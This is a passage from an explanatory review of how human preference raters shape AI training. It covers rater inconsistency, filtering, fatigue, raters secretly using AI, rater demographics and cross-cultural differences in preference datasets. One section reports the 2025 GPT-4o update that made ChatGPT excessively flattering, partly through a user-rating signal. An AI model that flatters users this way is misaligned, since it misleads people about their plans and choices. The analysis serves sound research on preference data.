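| No opinion: the rater answers only because the task requires it | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Ask again later |
| Opinion formed on the spot: the answer depends on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Reword the question |
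| Measurement error: the rater misreads or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the user's question got 47 and 1 | Change the order of the answers |
| Real preference, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | See whether the answer survives the other tests |

Another test compares a person's answers to different questions about the same value. For example, someone who thinks a brother deserves a share of an inheritance because of his sacrifices should usually favour other relatives who made similar sacrifices.

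These tests can't detect raters who consistently understand the question in different ways. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. They could then disagree about the reply that proposes a share for the brother, even if they agree about what the brother is owed. Researchers can find such differences by interviewing raters or by testing statistically whether a question works differently in different groups. The distinction matters because clearer instructions can resolve a misunderstanding but not a difference in values.

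The examples in the table come from PRISM, a dataset of scored conversations with AI systems. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as no opinion, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, 4 as measurement errors and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. These numbers don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers classified only inconsistent scores. The classification also depended on whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. A rater who gives the same greeting scores of 10 and 100 may have no opinion or may not be reading the replies.

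Ghafouri and colleagues reply that raters who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that their inconsistency varies with the content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of it, but how much it explains remains unclear.

It is also hard to say how often raters contradict themselves. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of scores for nearly identical prompts differed by at least 15 points. But in 70 of those pairs, the AI gave different replies to the same prompt, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently.

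In a second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Prolific participants each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers selected many borderline requests and told participants to use their own values. To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 71 percent of cases, a participant's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17 percent they were more than 30 points apart.

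The largest differences were between two requests for help with dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The one about ignoring alarms averaged 80 points, and the one about maximizing power output averaged 65. One researcher had judged the two requests equivalent, but participants may reasonably have thought they suggested different intentions.

### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters

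Participants in PluriHarms rated each request only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed an indirect measure of consistency. They had three AI models sort the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each participant who had rated at least five requests in a theme, they calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected for the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random

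A ratio well below 1 means the person rated requests within the theme more alike than requests in general, while a ratio near 1 means grouping by theme made no difference. Most participants had average ratios below 1.

The researchers then divided participants at the median. They report that removing those with high inconsistency flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of requests and moved average ratings by 13.2 points.

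The 18.6 percent and 13.2-point figures both appear to overstate the effect. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues describe simulating panels of five raters, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of the more consistent raters reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11 percent), and panels of the less consistent raters did so on 11 requests. The 18.6 percent apparently adds these two counts together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 percent. The 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Fewer verdicts would probably change in a dataset with fewer borderline requests.

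A bigger problem is that the ratio can penalize people for distinguishing between mild and serious requests. Suppose one person rates five privacy requests at 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while another rates them by how dangerous they are, at 30, 50, 60, 80 and 100. The variances are 16 and 584. If random sets of five of each person's ratings have an average variance of 900, the ratios are 0.02 and 0.65. A filter could then remove the second person, who may have read the requests more carefully.

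Filtering could also remove people with unusual views. Participants with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings on average (correlation −0.65), and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be permissive. But strict participants may have rated so many items near the top of the scale that their ratings had little room to vary, in which case the measure itself produced part of the correlation. Either way, a developer who used this filter would train on stricter judgments and might believe it had removed noise when it had removed a permissive viewpoint. Checking the demographics of the remaining raters wouldn't reveal the loss, because age, politics and other characteristics barely predicted the ratio.

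Repeating identical tasks would be a fairer test, since a permissive rater can pass by being permissive both times. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's tasks, with at least 20 other tasks between the original and its repeat, and 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They estimate that repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They leave open whether using the results to filter or weight raters improves the reward model.

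### Fatigue and distress

A rater's choices may also vary with their state of mind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, may lead raters to favour replies that offer immediate comfort. After a day of such reading, a rater might prefer a reply that consoles the user about the mother's death to one that raises the brother's claim.

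If distress pushes many raters in the same direction, collecting more labels won't cancel its effect. Suppose a share f of the labels comes from distressed raters, and distress raises their probability of choosing a particular reply by δ. The share of all labels that favour that reply then rises by f × δ. If f is 20 percent and δ is 15 percentage points, a reply that would have received 50 percent of the choices receives 53 percent.

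Raters who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If raters work in groups of n and their choices have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration and note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters.

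Preference datasets often record when a rater made a choice, and sometimes the rater's ID. They seldom record what the rater read beforehand, their workload and breaks, or the support available to them. In the proposed audit, researchers would estimate some of this from the share of distressing prompts among a rater's recent tasks, the length of work sessions and the gaps between choices. They would then look for choices that drift during a session, or that shift among many raters at once when a company changes its guidelines or policies.

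Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested the framework on data. Their planned pilot would measure comforting language in the output of an open AI model, Tulu 3, at three stages of training. Even a clear result would reveal little about human raters, because the pilot wouldn't examine their choices and another AI model supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3's training. A direct test would require companies to share data on individual raters. Most public evidence of psychological strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less on people who compare replies.

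### Raters who use AI

A rater who asks an AI model which reply is better would probably pass both golden questions and repeated pairs, so these checks may encourage careless raters to use AI.

Contractors who help train OpenAI's models have been fired for using AI to do the work, according to *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had been fired for this reason. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which supplies contractors for such projects, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

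Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast completion. The documents describe AI-detection software as unreliable and instruct reviewers not to use it or tell contractors why they are under suspicion.

These cases show that AI use occurs and can lead to dismissal, but not how common it is. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, and a document indicated that the projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Suppose companies had correctly dismissed 100 out of 10,000. If reviewers catch half of all AI users, 2 percent of contractors used AI, but if they catch one in 20, 20 percent did. Reviewers may also suspect honest workers who write like an AI model. Several of the signs appear only in written work, so the cases are a particularly poor guide to AI use among contractors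 who only choose between two replies.

Surveys estimate how many crowd workers use AI, but for tasks other than preference labeling. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that 34 percent of Prolific participants reported using AI for open-ended questions. Raters who choose between replies have one less reason to use AI because they don't have to write, but they could still use it to avoid reading long replies.

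When many raters use the same AI model, their labels can look more reliable than those of careful raters. Suppose 73 percent of careful raters prefer reply A and the AI always chooses it. Two careful raters agree 61 percent of the time. If 60 percent of the raters copy the AI, 89 percent of the labels favour A, and two raters agree 81 percent of the time. A company that rewarded agreement would pay more for these labels, even though they contain less information about people's preferences.

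A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose replies at random or intentionally picked the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. A free rider in a large public goods game could reason the same way.

Reversing a label does twice as much damage as choosing at random. If a tenth of the raters in the example chose at random, the share of labels favouring A would fall from 73 to 70.7 percent. If the same raters always chose the reply they liked less, it would fall to 68.4 percent. The effort model described earlier leaves out sabotage because it assumes that raters who aren't reading choose at random.

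Some projects appear to allow raters to use AI. The guidelines for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected preference labels from people and AI models, mentioned using language models and web search. But permitted assistance can also distort labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators who reviewed AI suggestions for subjective labelling tasks worked no faster, and their labels moved towards the AI's. Researchers who tested AI models against those labels could overestimate how well the models match human judgment.

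## Who rates AI answers and whom the systems serve

Raters who work carefully and without AI can still fail to represent the public if they differ from it in ways that affect their judgments. To check for this, researchers need to know who the raters are and who uses the system. OpenAI and Anthropic described some of their raters in 2022, but far less is known about the people who rate current models.

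### The raters of 2022

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked AI answers and wrote their own replies to delicate requests. The researchers favoured those who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time and wrote good replies. For legal reasons they couldn't hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

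Nineteen contractors answered an anonymous survey. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 89 percent had a university degree. The researchers describe the contractors as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, but only 39 percent of those surveyed gave their nationality as American or Filipino, and another 22 percent were Bangladeshi. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points in these figures.

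The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, from the same suppliers but not given a screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Selecting people who agreed with the researchers therefore doesn't seem to have made them agree more with each other. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, so this level of disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the contractors were careless.

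The dataset is of little use for studying such disagreements, because only one contractor judged most comparisons. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request, and a ranking of nine produces 36 comparisons. One person's ranking could therefore supply up to 36 labels, which carry much less information about public opinion than labels from 36 people.

Anthropic relied even more heavily on a few people. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company recruited highly rated American workers on MTurk and others through Upwork. Early in the project, about 20 workers supplied roughly 80 percent of the data. If they contributed equally, each supplied about 4 percent, so replacing one worker with someone who held the opposite opinion could move the overall result by about 4 points.

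Anthropic's researchers chose which workers to keep based on the quality and variety of their conversations with the model, not on their choices between replies. Workers and researchers agreed on the better reply about 63 percent of the time. The researchers call this poor, but two careful people who each had a 73 percent chance of preferring the same reply would agree about 61 percent of the time. The researchers also tried workers from other countries and found the quality considerably lower, though they relied on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

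More is known about the 324 American crowd workers in Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They tried to provoke harmful replies, and their choices between replies were used to train a model to score harmlessness. Of the 115 who answered a survey, none was under 25, only two were 65 or older, and only one identified as Hispanic. About 64 percent had a degree, compared with 33 percent in the census figures the researchers cite. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't test whether workers' backgrounds affected their attacks on the model.

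A more varied pool can still come from a single country. In *STAR* (2024), another study of harmful replies, 24 percent of participants were Black and 13 percent were Hispanic, but for logistical reasons the study included only people living in the United States.

### Raters in 2025 and 2026

Developers now hire many professionals through data companies. Mercor says about 30,000 work on its platform each week, and Scale AI claims a network of more than 700,000 people with degrees. These figures don't show how many of these people compare AI answers.

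The work varies widely. For the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, Gretel Kahn interviewed freelance journalists in Canada, India, Germany and the United States. One spent six months at xAI correcting transcripts, checking facts and flagging unnatural phrasing in the chatbot Grok. She recalled more colleagues from the humanities than from technology. Another labelled AI-generated videos for Meta and felt he wasn't using his journalistic skills at all.

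Skilled raters may judge writing and facts better than the average crowd worker. But a pool of graduates with professional experience could differ from the public in education even more than crowd workers do, and its members might also see family obligations or political questions differently.

Many data workers in the United States are poorly paid. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 of them and found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Most (87 percent) said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among those given an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. The survey covers many kinds of data work, and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate in preference labels. But it suggests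 that some poor labels result from how companies organize the work, not from a lack of goodwill.

Some contractors now rate replies to real users' requests. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to describe an OpenAI project that employs hundreds of them. A contractor reads the user's request, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarizes what the user wants, and then rates and criticizes several possible replies. Contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of how the user has used ChatGPT before and where the user may live.

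Real requests bring the work closer to what users need than invented ones do, but the contractor still has to guess the user's intention. Someone who asks how to divide an inheritance may want to know the law or want help making peace with a brother. Anthropic's early crowd workers didn't have this problem, because they wrote the requests themselves.

Who supplies the requests also matters. The InstructGPT researchers noted that their requests came mostly from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards those employees' networks. Today's requests may come from a much wider group, but companies collect them under different rules. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that Anthropic reviews conversations only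 from users who switch on a setting, while Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about human review, the company didn't answer at first but later pointed to a help page. If cautious users opt out more often, raters will see fewer of their requests.

AI models also do part of the rating. Coyne cites early studies in which AI feedback matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks at a much lower cost. In Constitutional AI, developers write principles and a model applies them to replies. This moves the question of representation from the raters to the people who write the principles. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group, such as one selected to represent the public, chooses the principles.

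For other tasks, developers can check answers automatically, for example by running computer code or comparing a sum with the correct result, but they cannot determine what the brother is owed this way.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how much of their feedback still comes from people. They also don't publish a full account of how many raters they currently use, how they select them, how often the raters agree with each other, or the raters' ages, countries, education and languages. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how far current raters differ from current users.

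### Comparing raters with users

Cox puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 900 million. The best evidence on users' ages comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 analysis by Chatterji and colleagues that drew on OpenAI's data. Among adults who had stated their age, people under 26 sent nearly half of the messages.

The table sets this beside the two surveys of raters from 2022. A cell is blank where no comparable figure is available.

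| | InstructGPT raters (19 surveyed) | Anthropic red-team workers (115 surveyed) | ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest adults | 26% aged 18–24 | None aged 18–24 | Ages 18–25 sent nearly half of adults' messages |
| Aged 55 or older | 5% | 16% | |
| Country | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | All based in the US | |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | |
| Language | Mainly English | | |

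The clearest mismatch in age is between the red-team workers, none of whom was under 25, and the young adults who send many of ChatGPT's messages. But those workers rated Anthropic's models, and Claude's users may be older than ChatGPT's. The InstructGPT raters were younger than the general public but may not have been younger than ChatGPT's users.

Counting messages also gives frequent users more weight. If a student sends 100 messages a week and a pensioner sends two, the student sends 98 percent of their combined messages. A developer who wants the average conversation to go well could reasonably give the student more weight. If the aim is to treat every user equally, each should count once. A developer who cares about everyone affected must also consider people who never use the system, such as the brother in the inheritance example.

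### Feedback from users

Companies can avoid some of the mismatch by asking users. OpenAI occasionally shows ChatGPT users two replies to the same request and asks which is better. Users know what they meant and often know the subject, but nobody pays them to read both replies. The company also can't easily insert golden questions or repeat old requests, because users decide what to ask.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify users who choose carelessly. The company generates one reply with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's reply more often, while users who click at random should choose each model equally often. The effort model that Liu and colleagues used for paid raters predicts how large the difference should be. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's reply 74 percent of the time,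 a fully attentive user would choose it about 37 times in 50, while a user who reads a fifth of the pairs and guesses on the rest would choose it about 27 times. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users and then how attentive each one is. The company trains only on labels from users who seem attentive enough.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who each made 50 choices. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. They trained one language model on all the labels and another on only the labels from the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive. In four comparisons, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. It brought no gain when both replies came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then chose each model's replies equally often.

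The simulation left out the main difficulty with real users, which is that they may disagree even when they read carefully. Suppose the stronger model writes long answers and the weaker one writes short ones. A careful user who likes short answers might choose each model half the time and look exactly like someone clicking at random. The filter would remove this user's labels, making the model less suited to people with similar tastes. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their requests into account when preferences differ, but a company would still need enough data to tell an unusual preference from inattention.

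Sincere and attentive users can also reward the wrong behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable replies. This was one of several changes that may have contributed, and OpenAI believed that together they had weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery. The episode therefore doesn't show how much flattery user ratings would cause by themselves.

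Screening raters for attentiveness wouldn't stop them from rewarding flattery, because someone can read a flattering reply closely and still like it. Some harm appears only after the user has given a rating. A person might approve of a reply that praises a bad business plan and discover the mistake a year later. Paid raters now help correct the problem. Documents that Cox saw show Project Lily contractors training ChatGPT to be less flattering.

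Users may also have a personal stake in the answer. In the inheritance example, the user keeps more money if the reply explains how to exclude the brother, and may give it a thumbs-up for that reason. The brother can't rate the conversation. An outside rater knows less about the family but has nothing to gain from either reply.

People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 60 percent of users like a reply and 40 percent dislike it, but those who dislike it are three times as likely to rate it. Only a third of the ratings will then be positive (60/(60 + 3 × 40)), so the ratings will misrepresent users' opinions even though each one comes from a real user.

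### When raters should resemble the public

Whether a developer needs raters who resemble the public depends on what the raters are for. In the first of Coyne's three views, raters extend the designers' judgment, so representativeness doesn't matter. Coyne would even expect such raters to be demographically similar to the designers. The example of the InstructGPT contractors suggests that this similarity isn't necessary, since people in very different circumstances can learn to predict what researchers want. On this view, it makes sense to test raters by their agreement with the researchers, and the researchers may overrule any label they think is wrong.

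Raters can instead supply evidence, and the right raters depend on the subject. A pharmacist is better qualified than a random member of the public to judge whether a reply gives the correct dose of a medicine. To find out what people consider offensive, a developer needs either a representative sample or raters who are good at judging public opinion. Removing raters because they disagree with the designers would defeat that purpose. The developer should also record the share of raters who chose each answer, because a 73–27 split describes the public better than the majority answer alone.

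Coyne argues that when developers want evidence about possible harms, a diverse pool of raters matters more than an exactly proportional one. If 1 percent of users are blind, a representative pool of 40 raters would probably include no blind people and could miss problems that a blind rater would notice. Including several blind raters would make the pool less representative but more useful for finding those problems.

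In the third view, raters have authority over the system as representatives of the public, so it is essential that the pool be representative. Coyne compares such a pool to a small legislature. Its members must be a random or representative selection, and the developer must agree to accept their decisions even when it disagrees. Even a randomly chosen pool the size of InstructGPT's would be too small for close decisions, because with 40 people and an evenly divided public, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. Workers on crowd platforms are also not a random sample, because they choose to join and companies choose whom to keep.

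Developers sometimes combine these roles in ways that conflict. OpenAI wanted contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, but it also selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. In its instructions, it asked for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but did not make clear whether contractors should apply their own standards, the company's or the public's. Coyne suggests this ambiguity may partly explain why raters often disagree.

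Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions. In the inheritance example, a lawyer could check whether the reply states the law correctly, and the company could decide how formal it should sound. It is harder to decide whether the reply should raise the brother's claim, because reasonable people disagree and no expert can settle it. Coyne thinks either the designers or a representative group could decide such questions. But a company that selects raters for agreeing with it can't present their labels as the public's decision, and it remains responsible for the result.

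## How far preferences change when the raters change

A narrow pool of raters distorts the labels only if the missing people would have chosen differently. In the earlier invented example, a shortage of older raters raised the share choosing reply A from 60 to 73 percent. Several large datasets now show how big these differences are in practice.

Labels vary partly because of the item, meaning the request and the replies offered. Nearly everyone prefers a complete recipe to one that leaves out the oven temperature. Labels also vary between individuals, since two sisters of similar age in the same town may prefer different advice about an inheritance. They vary between groups if, say, Brazilians and Italians choose differently on average. The remaining variation is noise, as when the same rater chooses differently on another day.

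Group membership can matter a good deal even if it explains little of the variation between people. In the invented example, age accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the users' choices (0.06 of a total variance of 0.24), because some younger people choose B and some older people choose A. The lopsided pool's answer still differs from the users' by 13 percentage points.

### Age, politics and ethnicity

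The largest comparison of groups is HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific to compare 28 AI models. They sampled from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and each group supplied at least 1,848 comparisons.

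Participants chose a topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on each of four qualities, such as communication style. All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to participants and would benefit if developers decided they needed more varied raters. The authors have published the data, so others can check the results.

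Someone who is 25, Hispanic and a Democrat belongs to three groups at once. The researchers therefore extended the Bradley–Terry model so that each AI model has a common score plus separate adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. They then weighted each group by its share of the population.

Model rankings varied most with age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, but Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34. Magistral Medium fell to fifth among Americans aged 55 or older, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups.

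Differences in rank can make small differences in preference look large. Petrova and colleagues note that many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in score could move a model several places. Each model appeared in only about 130 comparisons in the smallest groups and 190 in the largest. On their own, these would give a model's win rate a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, although the statistical analysis reduces the error by also using data from other groups. Noise affects the results for age, politics and ethnicity alike, so the finding that age matters most is more reliable than the figure of 2.8 places.

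The groups may also have talked about different things. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about sport, a model that answered health questions well would rank higher among older people, even if both groups would have rated the same replies the same way. The statistical model adjusts for who the rater is but not for the topic.

HUMAINE also provides little evidence about moral disagreement. Sixty-five percent of comparisons were ties on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10 percent on the overall winner. Almost three quarters of the conversations were requests for information, in which models seldom have occasion to behave badly. The age differences therefore mostly concern what people like in ordinary conversation.

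### Crowd workers and experts

Raters also differ in expertise. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between the replies of six AI models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged every comparison.

The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of the items, so "the expert verdict" often depends on how a researcher breaks ties. Jha avoided this problem by using only the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The experts and crowd workers gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these items, counting ties as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent. In a second dataset, where a benchmark's authors and outside experts rated the same replies, the two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5 percent of 246 comparable items.

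The 50.1 percent figure counts any difference in verdict across all items, whereas the 9.2 percent figure counts only opposite winners on items that were probably easier than average. The two figures therefore do not show that the choice of pool matters only a fifth as much as the choice of expert. The 23.6 percent figure is closer to a like-for-like comparison, but it also leaves out the items that divided either pool.

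The 9.2 percent doesn't isolate the effect of expertise either. Suppose experts and crowd workers have identical tastes, and on every item 80 percent of each pool prefers the same reply. With two raters from each pool, the raters within each pair would agree on 46 percent of the items. On 11 percent of those, the two pairs would choose opposite replies by chance. To measure what expertise adds, a researcher would also need at least four crowd workers per item, so that one pair of them could be compared with another.

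Despite these disagreements, experts and crowd workers ranked the six models identically. Many disagreements cancel out, because some help a model and others hurt it. Switching pools changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, and most adjacent models were far enough apart to keep their places.

Jha shows why a longer ranking would be less stable. Two neighbours swap places when the lower one's win rate rises, relative to the higher one's, by more than the gap between them. This relative change has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. A swap was therefore almost impossible across the largest gap in the ranking, 11.1 points, but had a 38 percent chance across the smallest, 0.8 points.

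If ten models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, neighbours would be 2.2 points apart, and each neighbouring pair would have about a 20 percent chance of swapping. The chance that none of the nine pairs swaps would then be about 0.8⁹, or 13 percent. Jha estimates the chance that at least one model changes place at 28 percent for six evenly spaced models, 86 percent for ten and 99.97 percent for twenty. The six real models weren't evenly spaced, and the closest pair alone had a 38 percent chance of swapping, so their ranking was more likely to change than the 28 percent estimate for even spacing.

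HUMAINE ranked 28 models, so the rankings were likely to differ somewhat between its groups of raters even if their tastes differed only slightly. When two nearly equal models swap places in a ranking, it makes little difference to most users.

### Countries

The best-known international dataset is PRISM, mentioned earlier for some of its inconsistent scores. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023. They matched samples of about 300 people each in the UK and the United States to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries. Participants were born in 75 countries, but all took part in English, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

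Participants first described their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI. Most then held six conversations: two on any topic, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something people around them disagreed on. Up to four of 21 AI models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every reply on a sliding scale. The researchers told the models to keep replies under 50 words so length would matter less.

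The models' ranks changed with the raters' location. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Ranks also changed with the topic. The model Zephyr did very well in conversations about controversial subjects and much worse in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Chance also affected the ranks, since Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people produced no clear leader among the top ten models. The roughly 900 participants outside the two census samples were spread across several world regions, so some of the regional shifts may be noise.

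PRISM's design makes it hard to separate the effects of people and topics, because participants scored replies to their own messages and no two people judged the same replies. Kirk and colleagues partly dealt with this by grouping messages that meant the same thing. In one group, seven religious and seven non-religious people had all asked whether God exists. People in the same group still preferred different replies, so topics can't explain all the disagreement. The fourteen people who asked about God are too few to show how much of it religion explains.

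The researchers also simulated what happens when a few raters choose a model for everyone else. Models chosen by 100 American men tended to suit the US population less well than models chosen by 100 people from the full US sample. When 100 white Americans chose, the population did slightly better on average than with a representative 100, even though non-white people did worse. Samples of ten raters picked poor models more often than samples of 100.

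No choice of raters could have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45 percent chance of being a participant's favourite among the few available.

### Replies that give raters nothing to disagree about

Groups that disagree can still produce identical labels if the replies don't differ on the point of disagreement. Suppose both replies in the inheritance example explain how to keep everything. Raters who think the brother deserves a share can't express that view in their labels, even if most people in their country hold it.

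Researchers at Meta found that AI models often produce such replies. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey nationally representative samples, totaling 15,000 people, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants answered in local languages, picking one of four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. For most requests, the researchers had selected three of the replies to represent two opposite values and a balance between them. The values came from the World Values Survey, which contrasts traditional with secular outlooks, and a focus on economic and physical security ("survival") with one on individual freedom ("self-expression").

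In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced reply but spread widely in both directions. Nationality therefore poorly predicts what an individual wants, just as it poorly predicted favouritism towards compatriots in the cooperation games.

Some of this spread must be chance. If the researchers divided the requests evenly, each participant saw only about seven on each dimension. If a traditional choice scores 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1, the average for someone choosing among the three at random would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The survey doesn't show how much of the remaining spread would persist if the same people answered again.

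When 21 AI models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41 percent of the participants' scores. When a model wrote four ordinary replies, the set included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time on average, and one emphasizing survival values 30 percent of the time. These figures rose to 60 and 53 percent when the researchers instructed a model to write four replies representing diverse values.

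Comparisons of ordinary model replies may thus understate how much groups disagree. The survey, by contrast, probably overstates how often raters would disagree about typical replies, because the researchers selected replies that would divide people.

Zhang and colleagues used the more varied replies to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. A separate group of 3,603 people from the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. These raters were hired through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour. According to *PLURAL* (2026), which describes another international dataset, PRISM is heavily tilted towards Western countries and too small to adapt a model to a single country.

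To separate the effects of individual raters from those of groups and items, researchers need several people to judge the same replies and each person to judge many replies. Of the three datasets in the table, only Community Alignment meets both conditions.

| | HUMAINE | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | US and UK | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
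| Comparisons per person | About 1 | 19 (median) | 67 (median) |
| People judging the same replies | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 requests |

### How much group membership explains

Most research on harmful content can't show how far preferences change when the raters change, because it doesn't record enough about the raters. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, screened 1,062 papers and found only eight datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. One was PRISM, and others contained judgments of chatbot conversations, AI-generated images or offensive comments.

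The researchers modelled each rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = overall average + item effect + rater effect + noise

The rater effect measures how strict a person is across everything they rate. Saakyan and colleagues then checked how much of its variance they could explain with the rater's demographics (age, gender and ethnicity) or culture (the part of the world whose values the rater's country shares). Each explained about 5 percent on average. In PRISM, demographics explained 2.7 percent and culture 1.4 percent. Culture mattered most in judgments of stereotypes in AI images, where it explained 18 percent.

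Five percent is small but not negligible. If raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 10 points and splitting them into two equal-sized groups explains 5 percent of the variance, the groups' averages differ by about 4.5 points.

This calculation also misses disagreements about particular items. Suppose one group objects to insults against religion and another objects equally often to insults against gay people. The two groups are equally strict on average, so the model would show no difference between them even though they disagree about most of the items.

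Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked at single items, after dividing countries into four groups by the two dimensions of the World Values Survey. They called an item culturally sensitive if raters in exactly one group would probably judge it unsafe. In most of the datasets, roughly 10 percent of items qualified. One was a comment calling the Roman Catholic Church "disgusting". All five raters from traditional countries that value self-expression considered it offensive, while none of the eight from secular ones did.

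Some of the 10 percent is probably due to chance. The researchers included groups with as few as three raters, and under their formula an item could qualify if all three raters in one group called it unsafe but only one of three in another did. A stricter threshold that excludes such cases reduced the figure to about 3 percent.

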